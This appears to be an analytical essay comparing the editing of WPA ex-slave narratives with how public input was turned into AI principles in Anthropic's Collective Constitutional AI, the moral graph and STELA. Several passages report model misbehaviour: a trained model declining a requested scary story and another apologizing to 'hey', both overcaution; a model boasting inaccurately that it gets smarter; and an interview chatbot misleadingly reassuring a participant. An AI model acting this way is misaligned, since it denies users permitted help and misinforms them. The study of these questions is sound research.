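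Portelli also thinks that the recording is the real document. *Portelli on the Difference of Oral History* (2015), a set of reading notes, summarizes his view that volume and rhythm carry meaning and social connotations that only musical notation could reproduce, and then badly. Speed matters too, but it is ambiguous, because a speaker may slow down to stress a point or for some other reason. Butler at least noted that Hamlin snapped her fingers and stretched out her arms. Ladson has Hamlin saying "De white race is so brazen," but doesn't indicate whether she was angry or amused.

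Butler's two write-ups of her conversations with Hamlin are a good argument against using heavy phonetic spelling to convey the sound of a voice. In the first she mostly wrote "over" and "to", but in the second she wrote "ober" and "tuh", though Hamlin's accent had presumably not changed. Butler's own questions are in standard English in both, although she must have had an accent too. Brown had raised this kind of unfairness in his notes, citing the sociologist Howard Odum's objection to the spelling "goin'". Even educated people seldom pronounce the "g", but writers mostly drop it when they quote the uneducated.

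The best case for light editing is that it lets readers attend to what a person said instead of laughing at how she said it. In *General Practice*, the sound archivists' association IASA advises transcribers to keep the speaker's words and grammar, so that "I were" never becomes "I was". It also says they should normally give known words their usual spelling and may leave out false starts. Brown's advice was much the same.

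IASA's example of a false start that can be left out is a speaker who begins to give a date, withdraws it, and settles on the autumn of 1916. Without the hesitation, a doubtful memory reads like a firm one. A historian with a recording can still hear the doubt, but the Federal Writers mostly left notes and typescripts, so the earliest surviving draft has to serve as the original.

### Why historians still use the narratives

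Some historians concluded that the damage was too great. John Blassingame left the interviews out of *The Slave Community*, his 1972 book on plantation life, because he feared they would make slavery look like a bond of mutual love and respect. David Henige thought they were reliable mainly on childhood, family life and genealogy, and called the project "largely an opportunity lost."

Blassingame's fear was reasonable. In 1998, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans taught a community college course in North Carolina and claimed, based on their analysis of the interviews, that 70% of slaves had been satisfied with their lives. The state branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, challenged the course. A percentage can look reliable even when it is calculated from hundreds of polite answers to white interviewers.

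But the same collection can be used to answer that claim. Escott could separate the interviews by the interviewer's race because the typescripts carry the interviewers' names. Rawick could identify cuts because state offices had kept earlier versions. The instructions also survive, so a reader who finds a page of ghosts and bad-luck signs can check whether the speaker brought them up or the Washington office had asked for them. The office did ask for such material in May 1937, after Lomax praised the Tennessee interviewers for collecting it.

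The Library of Congress argues that ignoring the narratives would be worse than using them with care. They are indispensable for understanding slavery as slaves saw it, but they are poor evidence of whether slavery was profitable, and plantation records are better for that. The scholar Saidiya Hartman doubts that anyone can fully reconstruct the experience of slaves, but she still reads the narratives in the hope of "gaining a glimpse of black life during slavery". Historians have increasingly drawn on the narratives since the 2000s, according to Huneycutt (2024), in *Memories of Enslavement and the North Carolina WPA Ex-Slave Narrative Collection*.

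The project left no record of how interviewers picked people, so historians can see that the sample is skewed but have no sound basis for adjusting the results. Interviewers reached less than 2% of the former slaves then living, and most of those they met lived in towns, although most Black people of that age lived in the countryside. The problem of getting a representative sample never comes up in the project's extensive correspondence. In July 1937, Alsberg instead told the states to concentrate on one or two of "the more interesting and intelligent people".

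With little effort, an organizer of value elicitation can make its own bias correctable. It can keep every version of a statement from the participant's wording to the final principle, record who made each change, and publish the instructions those people followed. If a language model did the condensing, the organizer should publish the prompt too. It should also publish the questions participants were asked, since we know Butler's questions were leading only because she printed them.

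Even when drafts are kept, people may not read them in time to ask participants about the changes. The Mississippi pages lay in the state's files for more than thirty years before Rawick asked about them. By then Pet Franks was almost certainly dead, and no one could ask him whether he minded that the man with the bell had been cut from his interview.

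## Anthropic's public constitution of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, invited about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They edited the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it, a method they named Collective Constitutional AI. Unlike the Federal Writers' Project, they kept their drafts, and Huang and colleagues published the data from before and after processing with a list of their judgment calls. An outsider can therefore follow many statements from an early wording to the finished principle.

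| Stage | Number | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | A survey company recruited them and the organizers screened them |
| Seed statements | 21 | The organizers |
| Statements submitted | 1,127 | The participants |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 | The Collective Intelligence Project |
| Distinct ideas kept | 95 | Votes set the ranking, and the length of Anthropic's own constitution set the cut-off |
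| Principles | 75 | Four researchers from the two organizations |

Huang and colleagues write in their results section that participants submitted 275 statements, but that is the number left after moderation. They do not mention in that section that the organizers had already removed about three quarters of what people sent in.

### Who took part and what they voted on

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic data. Participants had to report having talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and having read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed that this screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But discussing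 a product and reading about it takes much more interest than hearing of it, so the participants probably came from a narrower group than that 58%.

They took part through Polis, open-source software for collecting opinions from large groups. Its best-known user is Taiwan, where citizens used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in their paper *Polis* how participants write short statements in their own words and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, one at a time. They cannot reply to each other. For the 2023 process, the organizers changed the software so that people had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced repeats and nonsense.

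The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper gives an average of 34, which does not match these totals. A typical participant voted on about one in seven of the 275 statements on the list. The organizers never asked anyone to approve the list as a whole.

The first people to arrive needed something to vote on, so the organizers wrote 21 seed statements. In pilots without seeds, participants had often been confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. The organizers based seven of the seeds on Anthropic's own constitution. They think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them than other statements.

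According to the published lists, at least nine of the 21 seed statements are in the finished constitution, either alone or merged with other statements. One was based on a principle in Anthropic's constitution, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." The organizers turned it into the seed "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive," and later recast the seed as a principle identical to the original. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives a principle about freedom, equality and fair treatment as an example of a public principle similar to the company's own. That principle had also been a seed based on Anthropic's constitution.

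Participants voted for these statements, and other seed statements failed, including one about supporting democracy and one about respecting non-Western perspectives. Anthropic reports an overlap of roughly 50% between the two constitutions, but some of that overlap consists of ideas that Anthropic supplied and participants voted for. The level of independent agreement is therefore lower than the reported overlap.

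### How Polis measures agreement

Polis stores the votes in a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Because most people vote on only some of the statements, the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the grid to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups, and in 2023 it found two.

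An opinion group is therefore a set of people with similar voting patterns, who may have nothing else in common. The method used to detect the groups also affects how many there are and who is in them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the makers of Polis, says there is no one "right way" to detect them. It describes the algorithm Polis uses as old and very limited in the patterns it can find, though relatively predictable and easy to interpret.

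The organizers ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates. With two groups, A and B:

group-aware consensus = (share of A's votes that are "agree") × (share of B's votes that are "agree")

The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees with a statement and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution.

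Suppose that 70% of participants belong to the larger group and 30% to the smaller one. If 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 and is excluded, although 89% of all participants agree with it. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and is included, although it has less support overall.

Small and colleagues designed the measure to guard against a tyranny of the majority, and in this example it does. The formula does not include group size, so the smaller group's doubts count as much as the larger group's enthusiasm. But a minority can only keep statements out, not get them in. If 95% of the smaller group wants a rule and only 40% of the larger group does, the rule scores 0.38 and fails. The measure does not help when a minority needs something from the model that most people have never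 thought about.

A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because Polis divides the "agree" votes by all votes. If 80% of each group agrees with a statement and the other 20% passes, the statement scores 0.64 and fails.

Close results could depend on very few people. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements would have about 139, and a group with 30% of the participants would have cast roughly 40 of them. If 30 of those 40 were "agree" votes, the group's rate would be 75%, as in the excluded statement above. One more "agree" vote among the 40 would raise that statement's score to 0.74 and put it in the constitution.

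### Why the cut-off was 0.723

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and decided that the public constitution should contain the same number. Two people independently split the public statements into separate ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then worked down the ranking until they had 95 ideas. The score at that point was 0.723, which nobody had chosen as a standard of public agreement.

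Huang and colleagues matched the public constitution to Anthropic's in length and density for two reasons. They had not modified their training method and thought it was more likely to succeed with a similar constitution. Matching the two also made the resulting models easier to compare. These are good reasons for an experiment, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement a rule should need. If Anthropic had written a shorter constitution, the public constitution would have been shorter too. The median score was 0.70, so lowering the cut-off by 0.023 would have let in half of the statements.

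The researchers considered keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more weight in training. The model would then have reflected more of the range of views, but its training would also have included rules that one group strongly opposed.

One seed statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to meet the cut-off, so the constitution has no principle on this subject, which people clearly disagree about. Other statements had low support overall, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister".

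Most statements were much less divisive. The researchers' polarization index is 1 minus the gap between the share of votes that agree and the share that disagree. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with, for example, 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing. The researchers take this as a sign that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides". But few people would vote against some of the rules that entered the constitution, such as those that became "Choose the response that is most acceptable" and "Choose the response that is most worthwhile." The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

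A more basic criticism is that Polis does not produce consensus at all. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that its developers have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that software finds in their votes. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association that dropped Polis after one trial because it could see no substantive connection between the statements Polis had grouped as consensus.

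Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, defends the ban on replies. He says most people on social media read and never write, so a system built around voting can involve nearly everyone. That is a real advantage, since a few talkative people would probably have dominated an open discussion among a thousand strangers. But Connor also found a 2016 post in which Megill gave a different reason, saying that votes without replies form a grid that machines are good at analyzing.

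Her criticism is of Polis in general, but it fits the 2023 process well. Participants voted without a chance to discuss their reasons. A high score shows that people in both groups clicked "agree" on a sentence, which is useful to know, but they might have changed their minds after hearing an objection. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as an improvement they would like to see.

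### Removing and rewording statements

Moderation removed more statements than any other stage. Huang and colleagues report that the Collective Intelligence Project moderated "unilaterally", using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible. The researchers do not report how many it removed for each reason.

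The moderators ruled out some statements as infeasible, including "The AI should be up to date with all current events." They reasoned, correctly, that no principle could supply a model with news it had not been trained on. But this obstacle did not last long. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), which Anthropic published the following March, described models that users could connect to search tools. An organizer that keeps a list of infeasible requests can return to them when the technology changes.

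Another participant wanted AI to be "restricted from those with a criminal record". Many people would reject that rule, but it is not infeasible in the same sense. The company decides who may use its product, and a principle for choosing between two answers could not enforce that decision. By removing statements like this one, the moderators limited the public's input to the model's conduct and excluded the company's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process did not cover organizational or governance decisions.

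Where they could, the moderators reworded a statement instead of deleting it. They changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users," a light edit that also narrowed the rule to users. The reworded statement apparently became the principle of choosing the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The participant had prohibited an act, but the principle compares two responses by how users might perceive them, so someone has to guess what users would think.

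### Merging statements that people had voted on separately

After the vote, three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their disagreements by discussion. One participant had written, "AI should assist users with their questions, providing thoughtful and truthful answers." Another had written, "The AI should work to help us with information in an honest manner." The researchers combined these into a statement that the AI should help "in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner".

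Nobody voted on the merged version, though it is close to both originals and neither participant seems likely to object. The two agreement scores are for the originals, and the merged statement could score lower. If 86% of each group agrees with each original, both originals score 0.74 and pass. But as few as 72% of each group might agree with both, and if only those people accept the merged statement, it scores 0.52 and would have failed.

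That is the worst case, and the real overlap was probably much larger because the researchers merged similar statements. The votes can't show how large it was, though, because if Polis had handed out statements at random, only about 20 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on any particular pair. The organizers could have put the merged sentences to a second vote in Polis fairly cheaply.

Merging statements also removed some content. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" and to stick with facts. The researchers merged this with a statement about proven facts into a principle of preferring facts to opinion. The principle omits the request for concern, which may have mattered more to the participant than the rest.

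The researchers removed duplicates from the public's constitution because they wanted to avoid counting an idea twice and did not know how their training method would handle a long and repetitive text. Anthropic's own constitution was also repetitive, with the word "harmless" appearing six times, so the researchers held the public's text to a stricter rule than the company's. Huang and colleagues recognize that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. They write that they debated the decision and are not sure they made the right trade-off.

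Their published list of merges makes most of these edits easy to check, but it contains at least one error. It gives two statements about asking the user for clarification as the sources of a principle about accepting people of different races, ages and religions, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. Readers who want to know what participants wrote about acceptance have to check the raw data.

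### Recasting rules as choices

The researchers asked participants to write rules in the form "The AI should ..." because they found it clearer to the public than the usual form of a principle, "Choose the response that ...". They then converted nearly every rule to the usual form.

Rewriting participants' statements as principles turned prohibitions into preferences. Participants wrote "AI should never control humans", which became a principle to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". If both responses are bad, the model being trained is still rewarded for the less bad one. The training method requires a choice between responses, so some of this loss of meaning was hard to avoid.

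Choosing between responses can also reward only what is in their text. One principle prefers the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants presumably wanted an AI that learns. When the researchers asked the model trained on this principle whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and "The more data I'm exposed to, the smarter I become!" The comparison model, trained on Anthropic's constitution, replied that its knowledge did not change with new experiences, which was more accurate. The principle about improvement had apparently taught the first model to boast about improving, even though the same constitution had several principles about honesty.

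Another principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary." When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this principle declined, while the comparison model began a story about a girl alone at home. Whoever proposed the principle may have been thinking of a threatening machine and not of ghost stories, but nobody can tell from the principle alone.

Huang and colleagues had considered using participants' statements unedited, in place of X in the template "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X." This would not have solved the problem of scope, but every principle would have contained a sentence that people had voted on. They recognized that the template would avoid "too much editorialization" but rejected it because it departed from the style of a constitution that they knew worked.

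When fidelity conflicted with the needs of training, the researchers usually chose training. Their safeguards for fidelity were also internal to the team. Using three editors made it less likely that one person's reading would prevail, but all three came from Anthropic or the Collective Intelligence Project. Participants had a contact form for questions and feedback, but they took no part in the editing, and the organizers did not show them the edited principles for approval.

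### What training changed

The researchers trained two models in the same way except for the constitution. The public model used the 75 public principles, and the standard model used Anthropic's 58. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model that Anthropic offered at the time.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks questions that cannot be answered from the given text and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes instead. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion, nationality and disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the comparatively large improvement on disability.

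The two models were equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% on grade-school math, against 85.2%. People who compared the models in conversation found them about equally helpful. They judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the 2023 announcement reported no significant difference.

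A test of political opinion, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with Americans' answers, gave a more surprising result. The public model's constitution was based on the views of ordinary Americans, yet its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's answers.

The researchers think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to its principles about being unbiased. If so, the result does not count against the constitution. People can hold strong political views and still not want a chatbot to express any, and a model that follows their instructions will then resemble them less. Organizers therefore cannot measure fidelity by checking whether a model gives the same answers as the public.

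The public model answered questions of fact more readily. When asked if the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model declined to take a view on "controversial claims like whether the moon landing was fake". The public's preference for facts and objectivity seems to have improved the model in this case. However, the researchers wrote such prompts to draw out differences, so these examples do not show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

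None of the tests directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, which they call "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. A principle with overwhelming support can still have little effect if no training prompts are relevant to it.

Many technical choices outside the constitution could also change a model's character. One of these, in which the public had no say, was how much weight to give data about harmlessness. Too much weight led early versions of both models to answer "hey" with "I apologize, upon further reflection my previous responses were inappropriate and harmful". The researchers fixed this by changing the weight, and found that the balance mattered far more than they had expected.

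### What reached Claude

In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues claimed that the method increased "representation, accountability, and transparency". The claim about transparency is well supported, but the one about accountability is weaker because participants had no forum for objections and Anthropic could choose whether to use the result.

Anthropic used very little of the public constitution in Claude. The model trained on it was an experiment, and Claude kept Anthropic's own constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that most of Claude's principles were the same as those it had published in May 2023. The only one of the 75 public principles it named as an addition was that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

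It was also a merged statement. Participants had voted on "AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities" and on two shorter versions, one about accessibility and the other about understanding. The researchers combined all three, so participants never voted on the sentence behind the one adopted principle. This was harmless because the three statements were so similar and the merged version keeps nearly every word. But elsewhere in the document, Anthropic describes the principle as encouraging "respect for disability rights". None of the three statements mentions rights, which involve more than making a chatbot easy to use.

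Anthropic credits the added principle on accessibility with lowering stereotype bias. The 2023 experiment alone cannot establish this, because it replaced the whole constitution at once instead of testing that principle separately. Adding the principle still made sense, since the public had pointed out that Anthropic's constitution had no specific focus on accessibility.

The principle is hard to trace after Claude 3. Anthropic's later summary of how it trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its example of a source for the constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company replaced the list of principles, to which the public had added one line, with a long document written for Claude.

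In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, called the experiment a success. It hoped the work would go further, with communities around the world training models for their own needs and such processes becoming part of the large models on which other products are built.

One obstacle was the technical difficulty of training the models. Huang and colleagues doubted that they could have done it without close help from the method's inventors. A community group would find it very hard to repeat the training, though it could recount the votes from the published data.

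The Collective Intelligence Project later developed an open-source project for groups that want to write their own guidelines for AI. According to its *Community Models*, people without expertise identified needs that outside experts would probably have missed, such as putting legal counsel ahead of parole officers. Few of the 75 principles from 2023 are this specific.

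## Checking the wording with participants: the moral graph and STELA

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned participants' statements into principles without asking the participants to check the wording. Two projects from about the same time added a check. In the moral graph project, a chatbot drafted a short text about what mattered to each participant, who could then change or accept it. In STELA, researchers wrote rules based on group discussions and sent them to outside experts.

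### From a conversation to a values card

The first project came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, with a grant from OpenAI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to sentences like "The AI should be fun," which came out of Anthropic's process, because two people can agree with such a sentence for different reasons and it gives a model little guidance. They wanted to collect values in a narrower sense, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In this sense, a value is something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about beyond the choice itself. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend needs it to be open, but only the wish for an intimate setting reflects what that person values.

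Few people can describe their values this way unprompted, so a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed the participants. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

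The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or who else had. It then drafted a values card with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could keep editing the card until they were satisfied.

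### One woman's card

Klingefjord and his colleagues publish one of these conversations in full. A woman who had picked the abortion question wrote that the girl should not do it, because life is sacred to God and she would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion. Looking back, she was struck by how scared and worried she had been. She had since matured in her faith, and now tried to think of how others would feel.

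The chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", with the instruction "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." The card listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with those beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations where the beliefs guide decisions.

The wording left out her opposition to abortion, as the designers intended, because they were looking for the value underneath a position. But it also left out her fear and her concern for others, although she had named both when the chatbot asked what she paid attention to. She had never mentioned loyalty or blessing. The chatbot also introduced the talk of "aligning" actions with religion in its first reply.

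When the chatbot asked if the card was accurate, she wrote, "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. It asked if she would be satisfied with the card as it was, and she said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she answered. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

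The chatbot's reassurance was misleading. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, the goal was a single model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures. If such a model followed a card about "the user's religious beliefs", it would also apply it to Muslims.

There is a good case for overruling her, since a chatbot for everyone can hardly tell Muslims that their religion is false. An organizer who overrules a participant should record the decision, but here her objection ended up as a submitted card.

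### Which value is wiser

The cards alone don't specify what a model should do when two of them conflict, so participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. The designers define one value as wiser than another if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters.

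One pair of cards, for a context about motivation, was "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 wrote a story in which the narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted, then spends hours reading about astronomy and realizes that curiosity works better than force. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

When most people agreed and few thought the opposite, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows is the moral graph. They left out an arrow when people disagreed about its direction, which happened about 4% of the time, so the graph contains no recommendation for a model on those points.

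The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm built to rank web pages. A card scores well if arrows lead to it from other cards, especially from high-scoring ones. If some people judge card A wiser than card B, and others judge card D wiser than A, then D gets some credit for A's win over B, even though nobody compared D with B. The researchers liken this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question, instead of holding a vote.

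A value that few people start with can rise in the moral graph's ranking, which is hard under the consensus measure that Anthropic used. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of them (22%). As more judgments came in, it climbed the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is only one value in one scenario, but it suggests a way for experience to count without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

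The stories are the weak point because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so asking whether the person became wiser is a leading question. Participants might also have agreed with a well-told story about someone who drifted from one hobby to the next until they learned discipline. Reversing some of the stories would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It does acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people and that nobody yet knows how much.

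### How participants rated the process

For the trial, the researchers recruited 500 Americans to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. Afterwards 89.1% said they felt well represented, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

The paper also reports a fairness figure of 89%, but describes it in three different ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed their card was in a fair position. According to the abstract, 89% thought "the final moral graph was fair". According to an appendix, 89% of people with a "less wise" card endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own.

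These are different claims, and the first is the safest to rely on because it comes with a description of what participants saw. But that claim concerns only three of the 85 cards. Nobody asked participants to approve the graph as a whole, and a person can accept the place of her own card and still object to much of the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, one repeating Anthropic's question and the other asking about the abortion scenario. The moral graph got better ratings than Polis on every relevant survey question. Politeness alone does not explain the gap, since survey participants in both groups tend to be polite. However, many people would enjoy a conversation about their own lives more than voting on strangers' sentences, and the survey could not separate enjoyment from accuracy.

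### What approving a card proves

Participants could edit their cards, but neither the paper nor the institute's first report gives the number who did. This makes the 89.1% hard to interpret, because approval would mean much more if half of the participants had rewritten a line than if nearly all of them had accepted the first draft. The institute released data on participants' contributions, which may show how many edited their cards.

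Participants may accept values cards too easily, because the cards are fluent and make their owners sound thoughtful, and because saying yes is the quickest way to finish the task. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card was unusually persistent, but even she objected only to whom the card covered. She didn't dispute the phrase "loyalty and blessing", perhaps because it seemed accurate or because she had a bigger complaint.

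Before showing a participant a new card based on their conversation, the software searched for an existing card that a language model considered equivalent. If it found one, the participant saw that card instead and rated how well it fitted. When the researchers later asked about these merged cards, 95% of participants felt well represented by them.

Checking merged texts with the people concerned improves on Anthropic's process. But the 95% could mean that the software matched people very well, or that people accept anything close enough. To tell which, researchers could add a line the participant never said to some of the cards and count how many people object.

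A later study suggests that people can find an AI's account of their values convincing even when it has systematic errors. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then showed them what an AI had inferred about their values. The AI's predictions matched their answers to a standard questionnaire only moderately, and it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

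*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) also reports that five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own answers. Those five may have been right, since questionnaires miss things too. But the AI also changed how participants saw themselves. If a draft can change how people see themselves, their approval right after reading it is partly caused by the draft.

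The moral graph's designers reply that a card is harder to accept falsely than a slogan, because it lists what a person attends to when choosing, and only someone who has lived by a value knows that well. They also report that people endorsed their cards even more than their own first answers. People whose first answers were highly ideological might have felt that the chatbot was trying to convert them, but they felt as well represented as everyone else. This last finding is reassuring, but because nearly nine in ten people approved, there was little room for the groups to differ.

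Participants judged the process without having used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall "once moral graphs have real-world consequences that some disagree with". Approval may also go out of date. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams funded in the same program found that public views changed often.

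### Who wrote and reviewed STELA's rules

The second project, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), examined what groups with a history of marginalization in the United States want from chatbots. A Google DeepMind team held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants were women, Latina/o/x, African American or Southeast Asian people, and each session included members of only one group. Participants did not approve any wording.

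The discussions started from sample conversations with a chatbot. Outside experts listed kinds of offensive speech about each group, a language model generated conversations on those themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated them again. In each group's first session, participants could also say which themes were missing, and the researchers used their answers to choose samples for the second.

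In one sample, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot first says the engineer would probably be eligible. After learning that the engineer has worked in industry for five years, it says the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not tell and pointed the engineer to someone who could.

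Two of the researchers separately went through their own notes and the transcripts and drafted rules from participants' complaints and suggestions for better replies. For example, one participant's comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became the rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." The pair kept a rule even if only one of them had found it. This is more inclusive than a cut-off by votes, because one person's remark could become a rule.

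They then merged similar rules from different groups. Three rules against making assumptions about users or their preferences became one rule against assuming "any qualities about the user", including identity and intentions, "unless explicitly stated". The merged rule is broader than some of its sources and adds an exception, though participants had said similar things in discussion. The final set has 38 rules.

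Four outside experts in qualitative research and identity-based harms reviewed the draft rules. Each compared one group's rules with quotations from participants and commented on how clear and faithful the rules were. The experts had no reason to find the rules flattering, and they could catch a rule that went beyond its quotation. But they could not know what a participant had meant, or easily notice a point that both researchers had missed.

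An oral historian normally offers the text to the speaker for review. Researchers on the STELA project did not know their participants' identities, but still sent them a feedback survey after the sessions. They could presumably have sent the draft rules the same way, or asked for written criticism of a draft, as happens with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements.

Bergman and colleagues say the process was based on deferring to participants, but acknowledge that it was not fully participatory, since participants did not propose rules or control what the study produced. A second review checked the rules against safety practice, law and human rights, and found some tensions. The researchers kept its suggestions out of the published rules, so readers can see what came from the focus groups without the reviewers' changes.

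### How the rules differed from developers' rules

The researchers compared their rules with the developers' rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table covers seven of these categories and gives the share of each set's rules that fell into each one.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
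| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Developers wrote mostly about avoiding harm, while the focus groups put more weight on being impartial, giving useful context and not sounding too certain. Several participants wanted a polite chatbot but said it should never sacrifice the truth to be polite. Some rules were very specific. Latina/o/x participants did not want undocumented immigrants called "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin color.

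The choice of samples probably explains part of the difference. The researchers left out the most toxic material to protect participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against it. Participants also had little reason to bring up privacy or the long-term risks of AI when discussing conversations about offensive stereotypes. The STELA rules don't mention human rights, but this is therefore weak evidence that participants did not care about human rights. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the small groups and preselected samples must have left gaps. They also say it is not yet known whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules.

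### What later projects kept and changed

All three designers of the moral graph helped write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a broader research agenda, at the end of 2025. It keeps the values card and presents the moral graph as an example of what it calls "thick models of value", which build in some account of what a value is. It describes such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The 2024 paper had left training for later, and Klingefjord raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open model as a next step (*Wise AI*).

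The 2025 agenda also contains one of the best objections to treating approval as evidence. Edelman and colleagues warn that when instructions to a model grow out of long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They are criticizing methods that store values as plain text, and they expect more structure to help. But the structure of a card, which "Loyalty and blessing" fitted perfectly, restricts what kind of thing can go on it and does not show whose idea it was.

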